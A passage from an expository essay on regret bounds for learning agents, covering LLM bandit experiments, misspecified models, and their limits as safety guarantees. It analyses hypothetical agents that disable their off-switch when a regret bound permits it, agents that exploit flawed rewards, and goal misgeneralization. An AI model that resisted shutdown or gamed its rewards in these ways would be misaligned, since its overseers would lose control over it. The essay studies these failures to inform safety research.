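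Regret figures alone might not have revealed the problem. If 60 percent of runs abandon the best button early and lose 0.2 per step from then on, average regret after 500 steps is about 60. The worst-case limit for the best possible algorithm, √(2kn), is 71 for five buttons and 500 steps. After 50,000 steps, the same behaviour would cost 6,000, against a limit of 707. A language model can thus satisfy a bound throughout a short test while behaving in a way that must eventually violate it. (Krishnamurthy and colleagues give another reason for counting suffix failures, which is that rewards are too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones in so few runs.)

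The best way to present the history also depends on the problem. Summaries helped GPT-4 when the buttons' odds never changed. But in one of Park and colleagues' tests, where losses first alternated and then stayed constant, GPT-4 did much worse with a summary than with the full record, because a summary omits the order of events. A regret bound for a language-model agent would therefore have to cover the software around the model as well as its weights.

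Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, find that language models settle too early on an action that has done well, disproportionately choose actions that appear often in their context, and sometimes act in ways inconsistent with their knowledge. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between knowledge and action. *When Greedy Wins* also reports gains from training.

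### What newer models have changed

The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. These agents probably no longer need an outside summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expected better training and calculator-like tools to fix the arithmetic errors that may have made summaries necessary. An agent that can run code can also keep its own table of results or write a short program for Thompson sampling. If it recognized the problem as a bandit and took the actions the program selected, it would have that algorithm's regret guarantee.

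It is less clear whether newer models do this unprompted. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports that modern language-model agents often explore too little when they work with other agents. In its simplest test, an agent repeatedly hands arithmetic questions to one of two colleagues and has to learn which is more reliable. The agents' failure to explore is easy to see when they are compared with UCB, a bandit algorithm that is guaranteed to explore in this setting. The paper's remedy is to have a bandit algorithm choose the colleague instead of the language model. Its full evaluation covers seven models from four families.

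*DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without further training, still uses bandits as a minimal test and counts suffix failures. It points out that a language model, unlike a classical algorithm, must state its choice in words, and some of its answers may be malformed however good its judgment is. If 1 percent of answers lead to a random choice among the five buttons, and a random choice loses 0.16 on average, this adds 0.0016 to regret per step, or 1,600 over a million steps.

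The results about opponents are the ones from 2024 that depend least on the model. An opponent who can predict a model's choices can make its regret grow in proportion to time, however capable the model is, unless the model randomizes. A stronger model may randomize when there are signs of an opponent, but nobody has proved that it will.

### An unknown prior, followed by reinforcement learning

If engineers can simulate their training tasks, they can check an agent's average regret without any theory of how it learns. They draw 10,000 new clinics from the same distribution, let the frozen agent treat patients in each, and compare its score with that of the best treatment. Suppose its average regret is 2 percent of the maximum possible. By Hoeffding's inequality, they can be 99 percent confident that its true average is below 3.6 percent. This guarantee holds for any network, Bayesian or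 not. But it barely limits the agent's regret on a type of clinic that makes up only one in 1,024 of the distribution, so engineers would need to test that type separately.

Nobody can draw new tasks in this way from the distribution behind a language model's training text. We know roughly what the text contains, but not how it divides into tasks or how common each one is. Even if we had a complete list, the model's effective prior could be considerably wider than its data, as the experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest. A valid bound of the form ln(1/w) may well exist for a language model's forecasts in a particular setting, but we have no independent way to calculate w. We can estimate the regret only by testing the model in that setting.

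Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes the objective, so the derivation from log loss no longer applies. Suppose 60 percent of patients recover, and further training rewards the model for naming the outcome that occurs. The model gets the most reward by always answering "recovers". If it comes to give that answer 99 percent probability, its log loss as a forecaster is 1.85 nats per patient, compared with 0.67 for the correct forecast. Its regret grows by 1.18 nats per patient, even though it has learned what its trainers rewarded. The coin-flip tests provide weak evidence of such an effect, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two newer models were further trained to follow instructions.

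Reinforcement learning could help with decisions. The bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues learned from rewards alone and came very close to the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the lowest possible Bayesian regret. A company that trains a language model in thousands of simulated workplaces does something similar on a larger scale. The company also knows which workplaces it simulated, so it can sample new ones and measure average regret there, as the clinic's engineers did. But it can't assume that training has converged, since policy gradient methods can neglect strategies that the model rarely tries.

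The rewards in training must also measure what the company cares about, because regret is measured relative to those rewards. An agent with almost no regret under flawed rewards has learned to exploit the flaw. A regret bound for the simulated workplaces applies to a real workplace only to the extent that the training distribution includes it, and any particular customer's workplace is likely to have an extremely small share of that distribution or none.

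## When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent in a workplace unlike any in its training distribution is misspecified. Theorists have proved that some agents lose little when their model is slightly wrong, and that others can lose a lot. Most of these theorems concern agents much simpler than a neural network, so we need to check whether a deployed network meets each theorem's assumptions.

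### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

Some guarantees for forecasters hold even if every hypothesis is false. These include the mixture bound, the bound for gradient descent on convex losses and the certificates based on file size. Bayesian updating can still fail to settle on the best member of a class that contains no true hypothesis, which is one reason statisticians use tempered posteriors. Even a forecaster with a low log loss can be a bad basis for decisions.

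Suppose a software agent can run a maintenance job on a company's database. A successful job is worth $1, but one job in 1,000 corrupts the database and costs $5,000. Running the job loses about $4 on average, so the agent should not run it.

The agent has records of jobs that other people ran, and it considers two hypotheses. Each predicts whether a job will corrupt the database and whether it will take more than an hour. Half of the jobs take more than an hour, but the duration doesn't matter to anyone. Hypothesis A is right about the duration but puts the chance of corruption at one in 10,000. Hypothesis B is right about corruption but puts the share of jobs that take more than an hour at 53 percent. A's log loss is 0.0014 nats per job higher than a perfect forecaster's, and B's is 0.0018 nats higher.

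After a million records, A is ahead by about 400 nats on average, so B has almost no posterior weight. The agent acts on A and expects to earn 50 cents per job, but loses $4 each time. If the two hypotheses started with equal weight, the agent's log loss never exceeds A's by more than 0.69 nats. The mixture bound holds throughout, but log loss depends on how often each error affects prediction and does not account for the money lost.

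If a log-loss guarantee puts a model's forecasts within κ nats of the truth on average, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model misjudges an action's expected reward by at most the range of rewards times √(κ/2). Here the range is $5,001 and κ is 0.0014, so the model could be wrong by up to $132 per job. To guarantee an error of less than $1, κ would have to be below 0.00000008.

With enough records, a large neural network could learn both forecasts correctly, so it would not have to choose between A and B. But it may not have enough records of the rare event. A sample of 1,000 jobs has a 37 percent chance of containing no corruption, and a network trained on a sample without any can have an excellent log loss while giving a disaster any small probability.

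### What a small error costs an agent that chooses

Suppose an agent chooses among a very large number of advertisements. It describes each one by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. This is a linear bandit. Let e be the largest error that the best weighted sum makes on any advertisement.

If somebody else picked the advertisements at random, then with enough data the agent's forecasts would be off by at most about e. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, point out that the average squared error is then of order d/n + e² after n examples, where d is the number of features, so d does not multiply e. But an agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which is often one whose reward the model overestimates.

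Lattimore and colleagues analyse an algorithm that tests a small, well-chosen set of actions, fits the weights, discards the actions that look clearly worse, and repeats this with twice as many tests. With k actions and n steps, its regret is at most of order

√(dn·log(nk)) + e·n·√d·log n.

Per step, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second remains. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, e√d is 0.1 per step, or ten times the model's error, even without the constant and the logarithm. (An agent that knows e can avoid the logarithm.)

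A lower bound shows that every learner can face a loss that grows with √d, where d is the number of features. Suppose there are 10,000 features and a million actions. A 10,000-dimensional space has room for a million directions so close to perpendicular that no two overlap by more than about 0.105. Let each action's features be one of these directions, and suppose one secret action gives a reward of 0.095 and the others give none. A weighted sum that points in the secret action's direction predicts 0.095 for that action and at most 0.01 for any other. The linear model is therefore accurate to within 0.01 for every action.

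This knowledge doesn't help the agent find the secret action. Every other action has an average reward of zero, so the agent has to try them one by one, as in the password game. It needs about 500,000 attempts on average and loses 0.095 on each, nearly ten times the model's error.

With only 100 features, the directions can't be so close to right angles. For a million actions, the formula that Lattimore and colleagues prove then gives a minimum loss of about 0.0095 per step, which is no more than e. So at d = 100, their algorithm guarantees a loss of at most on the order of 0.1 per step, but they have not shown that a loss this large is unavoidable. The lower bound also applies only for about k/2 steps, because the agent has probably found the secret action by then.

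An algorithm that ignores the possibility that its model is wrong can do far worse. LinUCB, a popular algorithm for linear bandits, adds a bonus to the predicted reward of actions it is uncertain about. Lattimore and colleagues construct a problem where LinUCB fails, which we can describe as a drug trial. One unit of drug A raises a patient's health score by 0.5, and one unit of drug B lowers it by 0.5. The first 50 million patients each receive 0.01 units of either A or B. At this dose, A should raise the score by 0.005 and B should lower it by 0.005, but the linear model is wrong by 0.01 for each drug, so A appears to do slight harm and B appears to help slightly.

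LinUCB estimates from the data that each unit of A lowers the score by 0.5 and each unit of B raises it by 0.5. Each later patient can be given either nothing or a strong mixture of two units of A and one of B. The mixture would raise the score by 0.5, but LinUCB predicts that it would lower the score by 0.5. After so much data, LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty has shrunk to about 0.4, so it never chooses the mixture. It loses 0.5 per patient from then on, which is 50 times the model's error.

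Adding an allowance for e to the bonus prevents this. The corrected algorithm's regret is of order d√n + e·n·√d, up to logarithmic factors, but its designer has to know e in advance. Engineers who run a linear bandit on a network's frozen features could use this correction if they had a reliable bound on the error for every action the agent might choose. Low error on held-out data doesn't provide that bound, because it is an average.

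### Errors over many steps

When actions also change what the agent faces next, a good approximation can be almost useless. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider episodes of H steps with total reward between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and then following a given policy. They assume that, for every policy, a weighted sum of d features predicts these values to within δ.

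For some environments with S states and two actions, any algorithm that has a 90 percent chance of finding a policy within 1/2 of the best needs at least on the order of

min{S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)}

episodes. The environment in the proof is a tree. At each step the agent goes left or right, and only one of the final states pays a reward of 1. As in the bandit example, the features are nearly at right angles, so a weighted sum predicts all the values quite well without helping the agent find the reward. The lower bound holds even if the agent knows the whole tree and lacks only the location of the reward.

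The exponential term matters only if δ is well above 4/√d. With 100 features, the exponent reaches 1 when δ is 0.4, and the bound reaches a million episodes only when δ is about 1.5, which is more than the total reward. With 10,000 features, the bound reaches a million episodes when δ is 0.15, if the episodes have at least 20 steps. Du and colleagues note that modern networks often have many features in their last layer, so the bound can apply to them at fairly small values of δ.

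Another of their theorems concerns agents that learn a policy directly. The features can express the optimal policy exactly, with a clear margin between the best action and the other one, but every algorithm still needs on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes to come within 1/4 of the best reward. With H = 20 steps and d = 20 features, that is about a million episodes. So a network may need an impractical number of episodes to learn a policy it could represent perfectly.

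Theorists can prove positive results if they assume more about how values at different steps fit together. Many algorithms calculate the value of an action from their estimates for the next step, an operation called a Bellman backup. Even if those estimates are weighted sums of the features, the result may not be one. The inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest error that can remain after fitting the best weighted sum to such a result. If I is large, each backup can multiply earlier errors. For example, if errors double at every step, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps.

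Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, show that an agent can explore successfully if I is small. Over K episodes of H steps, with d features at each step and values between −1 and 1, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

H·d·√K + H·√d·I·K,

up to logarithmic factors. With ten steps, 100 features and I = 0.001, the second term is 0.1 per episode. The first term falls to the same level only after about 100 million episodes. They also construct environments in which every learner must have regret of this order.

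Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, searches for the most optimistic set of values consistent with the data, optimizing over all the steps of an episode at once. It requires the inherent Bellman error, I, as an input, and they give no efficient way to run it. The features also have to stay fixed, whereas a deep Q-network changes its features as it trains. The guarantee therefore does not cover a network that uses ordinary backups. We also can't establish by testing that I is small, because I is a maximum over all states, including those the agent never visits.

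### A bound that weakens with distance

Zanette and colleagues' result is Kosoy's example of the kind of guarantee she would like for agents in general. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls this direction agnostic reinforcement learning. The desired bound has the form

regret after T steps ≤ f(T) + c·D·T,

where f grows more slowly than T, D is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis, and c is a constant. If a hypothesis is true, D is zero and only the ordinary regret term remains. If none is true, the agent may go on losing up to c·D per step forever.

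How useful an agnostic bound is depends on how we measure distance. A natural choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the database example, hypothesis A is only 0.0009 from the truth. But the rewards have a range of $5,001, so a model at that distance can be off by $4.50 on each option, and a choice between two options can cost up to $9. The agent could keep running the harmful job without violating a bound of this type, because its actual loss is only $4 per job.

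Kosoy notes that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't seem to satisfy an agnostic bound automatically. A small example shows how the agent can fail to satisfy one. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. Door 1 pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and door 2 with probability 0.5. A harmless alarm goes off once every 1,000 steps on average. One hypothesis is right about both doors but assigns the alarm zero probability. The other is right about the alarm and door 2 but gives door 1 only a 0.1 probability of paying.

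The first hypothesis is within 0.001 of the truth, so an agnostic bound would allow a loss of about 0.002 per step. But this hypothesis gives no probability to the alarm, an irrelevant event, so Bayes' rule reduces the hypothesis's probability to zero when the alarm first goes off. The agent then believes the other hypothesis, uses door 2 forever, and loses 0.4 per step.

Kosoy proposes using partial models to restore the connection. For each ordinary hypothesis, she constructs a generalized partial model that guarantees less reward the further the environment is from that hypothesis. Low infra-Bayesian regret for these models then implies the agnostic bound.

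Appel and Kosoy (2025) are more sceptical of bounds with a term that grows with distance. Most existing bounds of this kind are for agents that estimate the values of actions without modelling the environment. They also usually need a model that is accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside some region. For example, a delivery robot may have an excellent model of the streets and a useless one of the insides of buildings. The distance D then depends on the buildings, even if the robot never enters one. A partial model could leave the insides of buildings unspecified, but its guarantee would be of little use if the job requires the robot to go indoors.

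No current theorem gives either kind of bound for an agent trained by SGD. Even if one did, engineers would need to estimate D for the environment where they deploy the agent. They can measure the model's errors in the situations they test, but an agent that acts on its model may reach situations they didn't test.

### The cost of a wrong prior

An agent can also have the right hypotheses but the wrong probabilities for them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study posterior sampling in this situation. Nature draws an environment from the true prior, while the agent updates and samples from a different one. If the total variation distance between the priors is ε, the wrong prior costs the agent at most

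2·H²·ε·B

in expected reward over H steps, where B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions.

The proof compares two agents, one with each prior. Some data could make their posteriors very different, but such data are rare enough that the posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average at every step. If the agents have seen the same data, they therefore choose different actions with probability at most 2ε per step. Over H steps, the probability that they ever diverge is at most 2Hε. If they do, the loss is at most B per step, or HB in total, so the expected loss is at most 2Hε × HB = 2H²Bε.

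Suppose that 1 percent of real clinics are of a type that the program's prior gives zero probability, and that the prior is otherwise correct. Then ε is 0.01, and B is 0.4 if treatments cure either 80 or 40 percent of patients. Over ten patients, the program loses at most 0.8 recoveries on average because of the wrong prior, compared with a worst possible loss of 4. Once H reaches 1/(2ε), which is 50 patients here, the bound is uninformative because it is at least as large as the worst possible loss.

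A better proof could not remove the dependence on H² in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues find pairs of priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, in problems with many more actions than steps. A different argument applies over very long periods. A prior that gives the true environment any positive weight should eventually lead to good behaviour, although the earlier bound R/w shows how long this can take.

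These theorems cover algorithms whose actions change only a little when the posterior changes a little, including those that choose actions using a few posterior samples. They apply to a neural agent to the extent that it imitates such an algorithm in its context, as Lee and colleagues' transformer does if it fits its training distribution exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues' regret bound, unlike Lee and colleagues', remains useful if a small share of the environments in deployment were absent from training, as long as the episodes are short.

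A simpler guarantee holds for any frozen agent. The agent's expected regret in any one clinic is between 0 and 0.4H. If the mix of real clinics is within ε of the mix in the simulator, its average regret in real clinics can exceed its average regret in the simulator by at most 0.4εH. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 patients per clinic, this is four recoveries. Engineers can therefore bound the agent's average regret in real clinics by measuring its average regret in simulation, as before, and adding four.

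The four extra recoveries are an average, so they could come entirely from the 1 percent of clinics that are unfamiliar, each of which loses 400. For a single clinic whose type had a weight of 1/1,024 in training, ε is 0.999, so neither bound is useful.

An agent's designers could instead learn the right prior from earlier deployments. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes can grow as the square of the number of actions if the rewards of different actions are independent, and as the fourth power if they may be correlated. It also grows as the inverse square of the prior's error, so a prior ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many episodes.

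### Data that confirm a false model

More data may not correct a wrong model if the agent's own actions determine what data it sees. A standard example in economics is a monopolist whose model of the demand curve is wrong.

Suppose a company sells a product that costs nothing to make. At a price of p dollars, it sells 100 − 2p units a day on average. The best price is $25, which brings in $1,250 a day. The company's pricing program, however, assumes that each $1 increase in price reduces sales by only one unit a day. It models daily sales as a − p and learns a from the data.

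If the program charges $25, it sells 50 units a day and infers that a is 75. The best price under that model is a/2, or $37.50. At the new price it sells 25 units, which implies that a is 62.5 and that the price should be $31.25. With further adjustments, the price approaches $33.33. At that price, the program sells 33.33 units a day and infers that a is 66.67. The best price for that value of a is again $33.33, so the program stops changing the price.

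At this price, the program's predictions match its average sales exactly, and no hypothesis in its class could predict them better, so its prediction regret is tiny. But it earns $1,111 a day instead of $1,250, so its regret in earnings grows by $139 every day.

In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo named such a steady state a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent's actions must be optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs may give weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions generate, as measured by KL divergence. It is named partly after Robert Berk, who had studied how a misspecified Bayesian's posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses. The behaviour of misspecified Bayesian agents may never settle down, but Esponda and Pouzo showed that if it does, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

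The clinic program that stopped trying treatment A could have represented the truth and only needed to explore. But exploring would not lead the pricing program to the right demand curve, because every hypothesis it considers has the wrong slope. If it charged $30, it would sell 40 units instead of the 36.67 it expected, but it could respond only by choosing a compromise value for a.

A neural network can represent both slopes, so it wouldn't be trapped in the same way. But if it almost always charges $33.33, its sales data are compatible with any slope, and its predictions for other prices depend on its earlier training and on which functions SGD tends to find. If it predicts that each extra dollar loses one customer, it will stay at $33.33 too. A flexible network therefore still needs to explore other prices.

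A program could also ignore demand curves and treat each of 50 possible prices as a separate action in a bandit problem. If $25 is one of the prices and daily revenue never exceeds $2,000, the bandit-theory limit of √(2kn) for k actions over n days gives a regret of $20,000·√n for the best possible algorithm. This is less than the misspecified program's loss only after about 21,000 days, or 57 years. So a false model can be a better basis for decisions than no model for a long time, even though the program using it never stops losing money.

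### Which results apply to neural networks

As with the infra-Bayesian theorems, some results hold for every learner and others only for particular algorithms. The proofs of the general lower bounds use two or more environments that produce the same observations until the agent happens to try the right action, so no learner can tell them apart before then.

| Result | Learners it covers | What it implies for a neural agent |
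|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for linear bandits (Lattimore and colleagues) | All | It can't do better on the problems in the proof |
| Failure of LinUCB (Lattimore and colleagues) | LinUCB with its usual bonus | It might avoid this failure |
| Exponential lower bounds (Du and colleagues) | All, including those that know the transitions | It can't do better without other information about the reward |
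| Regret bound for small Bellman error (Zanette and colleagues) | ELEANOR | It has no guarantee |
| Limit on the cost of a wrong prior (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Posterior sampling and similar algorithms | It has a guarantee only if it behaves like one of them |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Agents that act on their best-fitting hypothesis | It can get stuck in the same way, but need not |

Of these, the lower bounds for all learners are the most relevant to networks that learn their own features. Du and colleagues say their results extend to neural networks because linear functions are a special case of what a network can compute. This is true for the environments in the proof. In the tree, every unsuccessful episode gives zero reward, so the agent has nothing from which to learn better features, and a more flexible network doesn't help it find the reward.

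A network won't necessarily do this badly in a real environment. The errors e and δ depend on both the environment and the features, and training may find features with a smaller error. But bigger networks also tend to have more features, and the linear bandit bound depends on e√d and the exponential one on dδ². A network with four times as many features must therefore more than halve its error to make either quantity smaller.

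With exact features, an agent can sometimes avoid needing exponentially many episodes. Du and colleagues cite a theorem by Wen and Van Roy showing that, in environments without randomness, an agent can learn the optimal policy in polynomially many episodes if a weighted sum of the features predicts the optimal values perfectly. But the theorem requires the features to be right everywhere, and a network has to learn its features from the situations it has seen.

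Real tasks are often easier than the ones in the proofs, where every wrong answer earns the same reward. A programming agent can usually see that it has passed six tests out of ten, which gives it some information about which changes to keep. Zanette and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that algorithms will do well on problems less pathological than those used to prove the lower bounds. We would need to know what kind of partial feedback a task provides before we could derive a bound from it.

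Pretraining changes the problem more fundamentally, because it gives the agent information that the lower bounds assume it lacks. According to Du and colleagues, an agent that can watch an expert needs only a polynomial number of examples to learn by simple imitation, provided the optimal policy is linear in the agent's features. Language models are trained on a huge number of accounts of how people solved problems, which plausibly explains why agents built from them succeed at long tasks that they could never have solved by random exploration. The exponential bounds still apply to any part of a task that those accounts don't cover. For example, a model trained on every public manual for a company's software still has to search for a setting that only the company's staff know about.

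## What a true bound would still permit

Suppose researchers overcame these obstacles and proved a non-vacuous regret bound for an agent that a company deploys. Byrnes doubts that anyone will do this for an AI of human ability, but he has explained what Kosoy hopes would follow. The designers would choose an objective on which unsafe behaviour, such as an agent disabling its own off-switch, scores badly. Since the bound excludes low scores, the agent would leave the switch alone.

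Byrnes can't point to a particular flaw in this argument, but it seems too easy to him. Whenever he considers a plausible design for human-level AI, he concludes that it would be very hard to prove that the AI will let people switch it off. The argument is valid, but how much it rules out depends on how large the regret bound is compared with the loss the unwanted behaviour would cause.

### A week without clean water

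Suppose an agent runs a city's water plant and makes one decision per minute. It earns a reward of 1 for every minute in which the water is clean, and the best policy keeps the water clean throughout. Suppose also that the agent's regret over a million minutes, or almost two years, is at most 10,000. (The formula DG√T gave the same limit for a convex problem.) The average loss is then at most 0.01 per minute, so the water could be dirty for one minute in every hundred. The same bound also permits the agent to run the plant perfectly until a single bad decision contaminates the supply for 10,000 minutes, about a week.

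No run can score more than the benchmark here, so a disaster that costs L and has probability p adds at least p·L to the expected regret. If the regret is at most R, then

p ≤ R/L.

With R = 10,000, a disaster that adds 500,000 to regret has a probability of at most 2 percent, but one that adds 10,000 could be certain.

The timing of the disaster therefore matters. Suppose the agent also loses its reward for every minute its off-switch doesn't work. If it disables the switch for good at the halfway point, it loses 500,000, so the bound makes this unlikely. If it waits until the last week, it loses no more than 10,000, and the bound allows it to do this every time. Nothing that happens after the millionth minute counts towards regret.

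A larger penalty for disabling the switch wouldn't help, because regret limits such as DG√T and √(2kn) are proportional to the range of possible rewards. If the designers subtracted a million points and the limit stayed at 10,000, the probability of disabling the switch would be at most 1 percent. But if one step can lose a million points instead of one, the limit rises from 10,000 to about 10 billion, which would permit 10,000 such disasters. The designers would need a theorem that limits the probability of the disaster directly, or one whose regret limit grows more slowly than the penalty.

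Bounds on total regret are better suited to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes situations, in which we care very little about any small number of decisions. They therefore suit an agent that recommends films better than one that controls a water supply.

A regret bound also assumes that the agent affects the world only through its official actions. A real program runs on a physical computer and might affect the world in other ways, for example through a fault in the operating system. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem. She says designers could in principle run the agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

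### Two buttons and an adviser

In a starker version of Kosoy's example of a choice between two irreversible actions, one button sends you to heaven and another sends you to hell. You can't find out which is which without pressing one, and if you press neither within a minute, you go to hell. As in the earlier version, no learner can have low regret in both possible worlds.

Theorists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains that some episodic bounds don't require the environment to reset. They compare the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, taking earlier events as given. If the water agent destroys a pump in its third episode, the benchmark from the fourth episode onwards is the best any policy could do without the pump. The agent can then have low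 regret even if the plant is ruined. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

Her alternative is to give the agent an adviser, normally a human. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the adviser act and watches what happens. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent uses a version of posterior sampling, but before acting, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates.

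In the case of the two buttons, the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, the left button leads to heaven and the adviser presses it. Under the second, the right button leads to heaven and the adviser presses that one. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses the left button, which had zero probability under the second hypothesis, so the agent rules that hypothesis out. It has avoided hell without taking a risk, and it can press the left button itself if it faces the same panel again.

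The theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, the adviser has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. It also assumes a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. Under these assumptions, the bound on regret grows as the 3/4 power of the agent's planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret is 1,000 times as high, but the agent delegates only about ten times as many actions in total.

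The constants are again large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, ε is 0.1, and an ordinary mistake loses about nine steps' reward. Even if we set an unspecified constant in the formula to 1, the bound is vacuous for horizons shorter than about 460 million steps. A tighter bound wouldn't rule out falling into a trap either. The algorithm discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so it may occasionally discard the true one and then mistake a fatal action for a safe one. A bound of 1 percent of the maximum regret would permit a 1 percent chance of losing everything at the start.

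### How much the adviser has to know

Byrnes illustrates the arrangement with a person and an AI that take turns at one computer keyboard, so both have the same actions available. The arrangement would be harder to apply to a person and a robot cooking onion soup together, because they have different arms and move at the same time.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, questioned the assumption that the adviser avoids catastrophes, because a person who acts sensibly when working alone may not do so in the middle of a plan the AI has started. If the AI is building a nuclear reactor and the adviser doesn't understand reactors, the adviser's next action may not be safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would continue in the same style when it acted. The adviser wouldn't build a reactor without reading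 an explanation first, so an AI that imitates the adviser wouldn't either. Taylor replied that this amounts to making the AI transparent. Kosoy answered that the transparency would follow from the learning method without a separate technique, but she had no formal analysis of the idea.

In a later proposal, she allows for advisers who sometimes fall into traps, and requires only that the AI not make failure more likely than it would be if the person worked alone. In Byrnes's illustration, a woman working on a hard problem correctly estimates that she has at most a 1 percent chance of failing irreversibly in the next hour. The AI draws five plans at random from its model of what she might do, and follows the one it expects her to feel most optimistic about afterwards. Each plan has at most a 1 percent chance of causing disaster, so the chance that any of the five does is at most 5 percent,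 even if the AI badly misjudges them. The AI takes over for the hour only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The calculation assumes that her estimates are well calibrated and that the AI predicts her accurately.

The agent could also start from actions that people already know are safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an approach in which exploring these actions reveals more safe actions, which the agent can then explore too. The benchmark is then the best policy the agent can discover safely, so an agent could satisfy the bound and still miss much better policies that it has no safe way to test. Maximizing expected reward under the prior instead of seeking a regret bound doesn't make the problem easy, because when there are traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of hypotheses.

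All these methods rely on someone knowing what is dangerous, and Kosoy has asked how humanity learned this. She speculated that our environment is fairly forgiving, since one person or a small group can rarely lead everyone into a trap. Taylor objected that people dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals, and have so far avoided nuclear war, by thinking ahead rather than by trial and error. Kosoy noted that governments acted on the ozone layer only after some of the damage was visible. If she is right, humanity's past offers little reassurance about agents that could do irreversible harm on their own.

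### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also do harm in a world without traps if its bound is an average over its training conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end.

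The agent learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They also tested the agent on levels where it could pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall or the coin.

The agent still picks up many coins, because they are often in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

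Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of ability, where an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. An agent stuck against a wall and an agent running skilfully in the wrong direction have the same regret if both miss the coin. The difference doesn't matter in a video game, but in a less restricted setting the competent agent is more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to reach states that an incompetent one would never find.

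More varied training made agents much more likely to pursue the coin, even when its position was random in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. An average regret bound wouldn't have predicted these improvements. If 2 percent of levels have random coins and an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of them, the agent loses only 1 percent of the possible reward. A guarantee that average regret is below 1 percent would therefore barely distinguish this agent from one that pursues the coin.

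In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that formalizes this observation. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze out of 1,000. Suppose also that training finds some policy whose average score is within 0.005 of the best. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.001 below the best on average, so it meets this condition. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of mazes after deployment, and going to the corner in those mazes lowers the score by at least 0.8, the same mouse scores at least 0.72 below the best on average.

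They prove that a different training objective excludes this behaviour. An adversary chooses the mazes on which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent is trained to minimise this worst-case regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps giving it mazes with the cheese far from the corner. In their basic setting, the agent sees the whole maze, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every maze. A policy within 0.005 of this ideal has regret of at most 0.005 on each maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes after deployment.

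So the first guarantee is weak because it averages over the training mazes, not because it concerns regret. A guarantee for each environment separately, which Kosoy also wants, doesn't have this weakness. But training can provide one only if the adversary can generate the unusual mazes, the reward is correct in them, and training comes close to the minimax solution. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on small grid worlds, existing methods that train on high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, but they didn't always come close to that solution and sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

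### When low regret requires cheating

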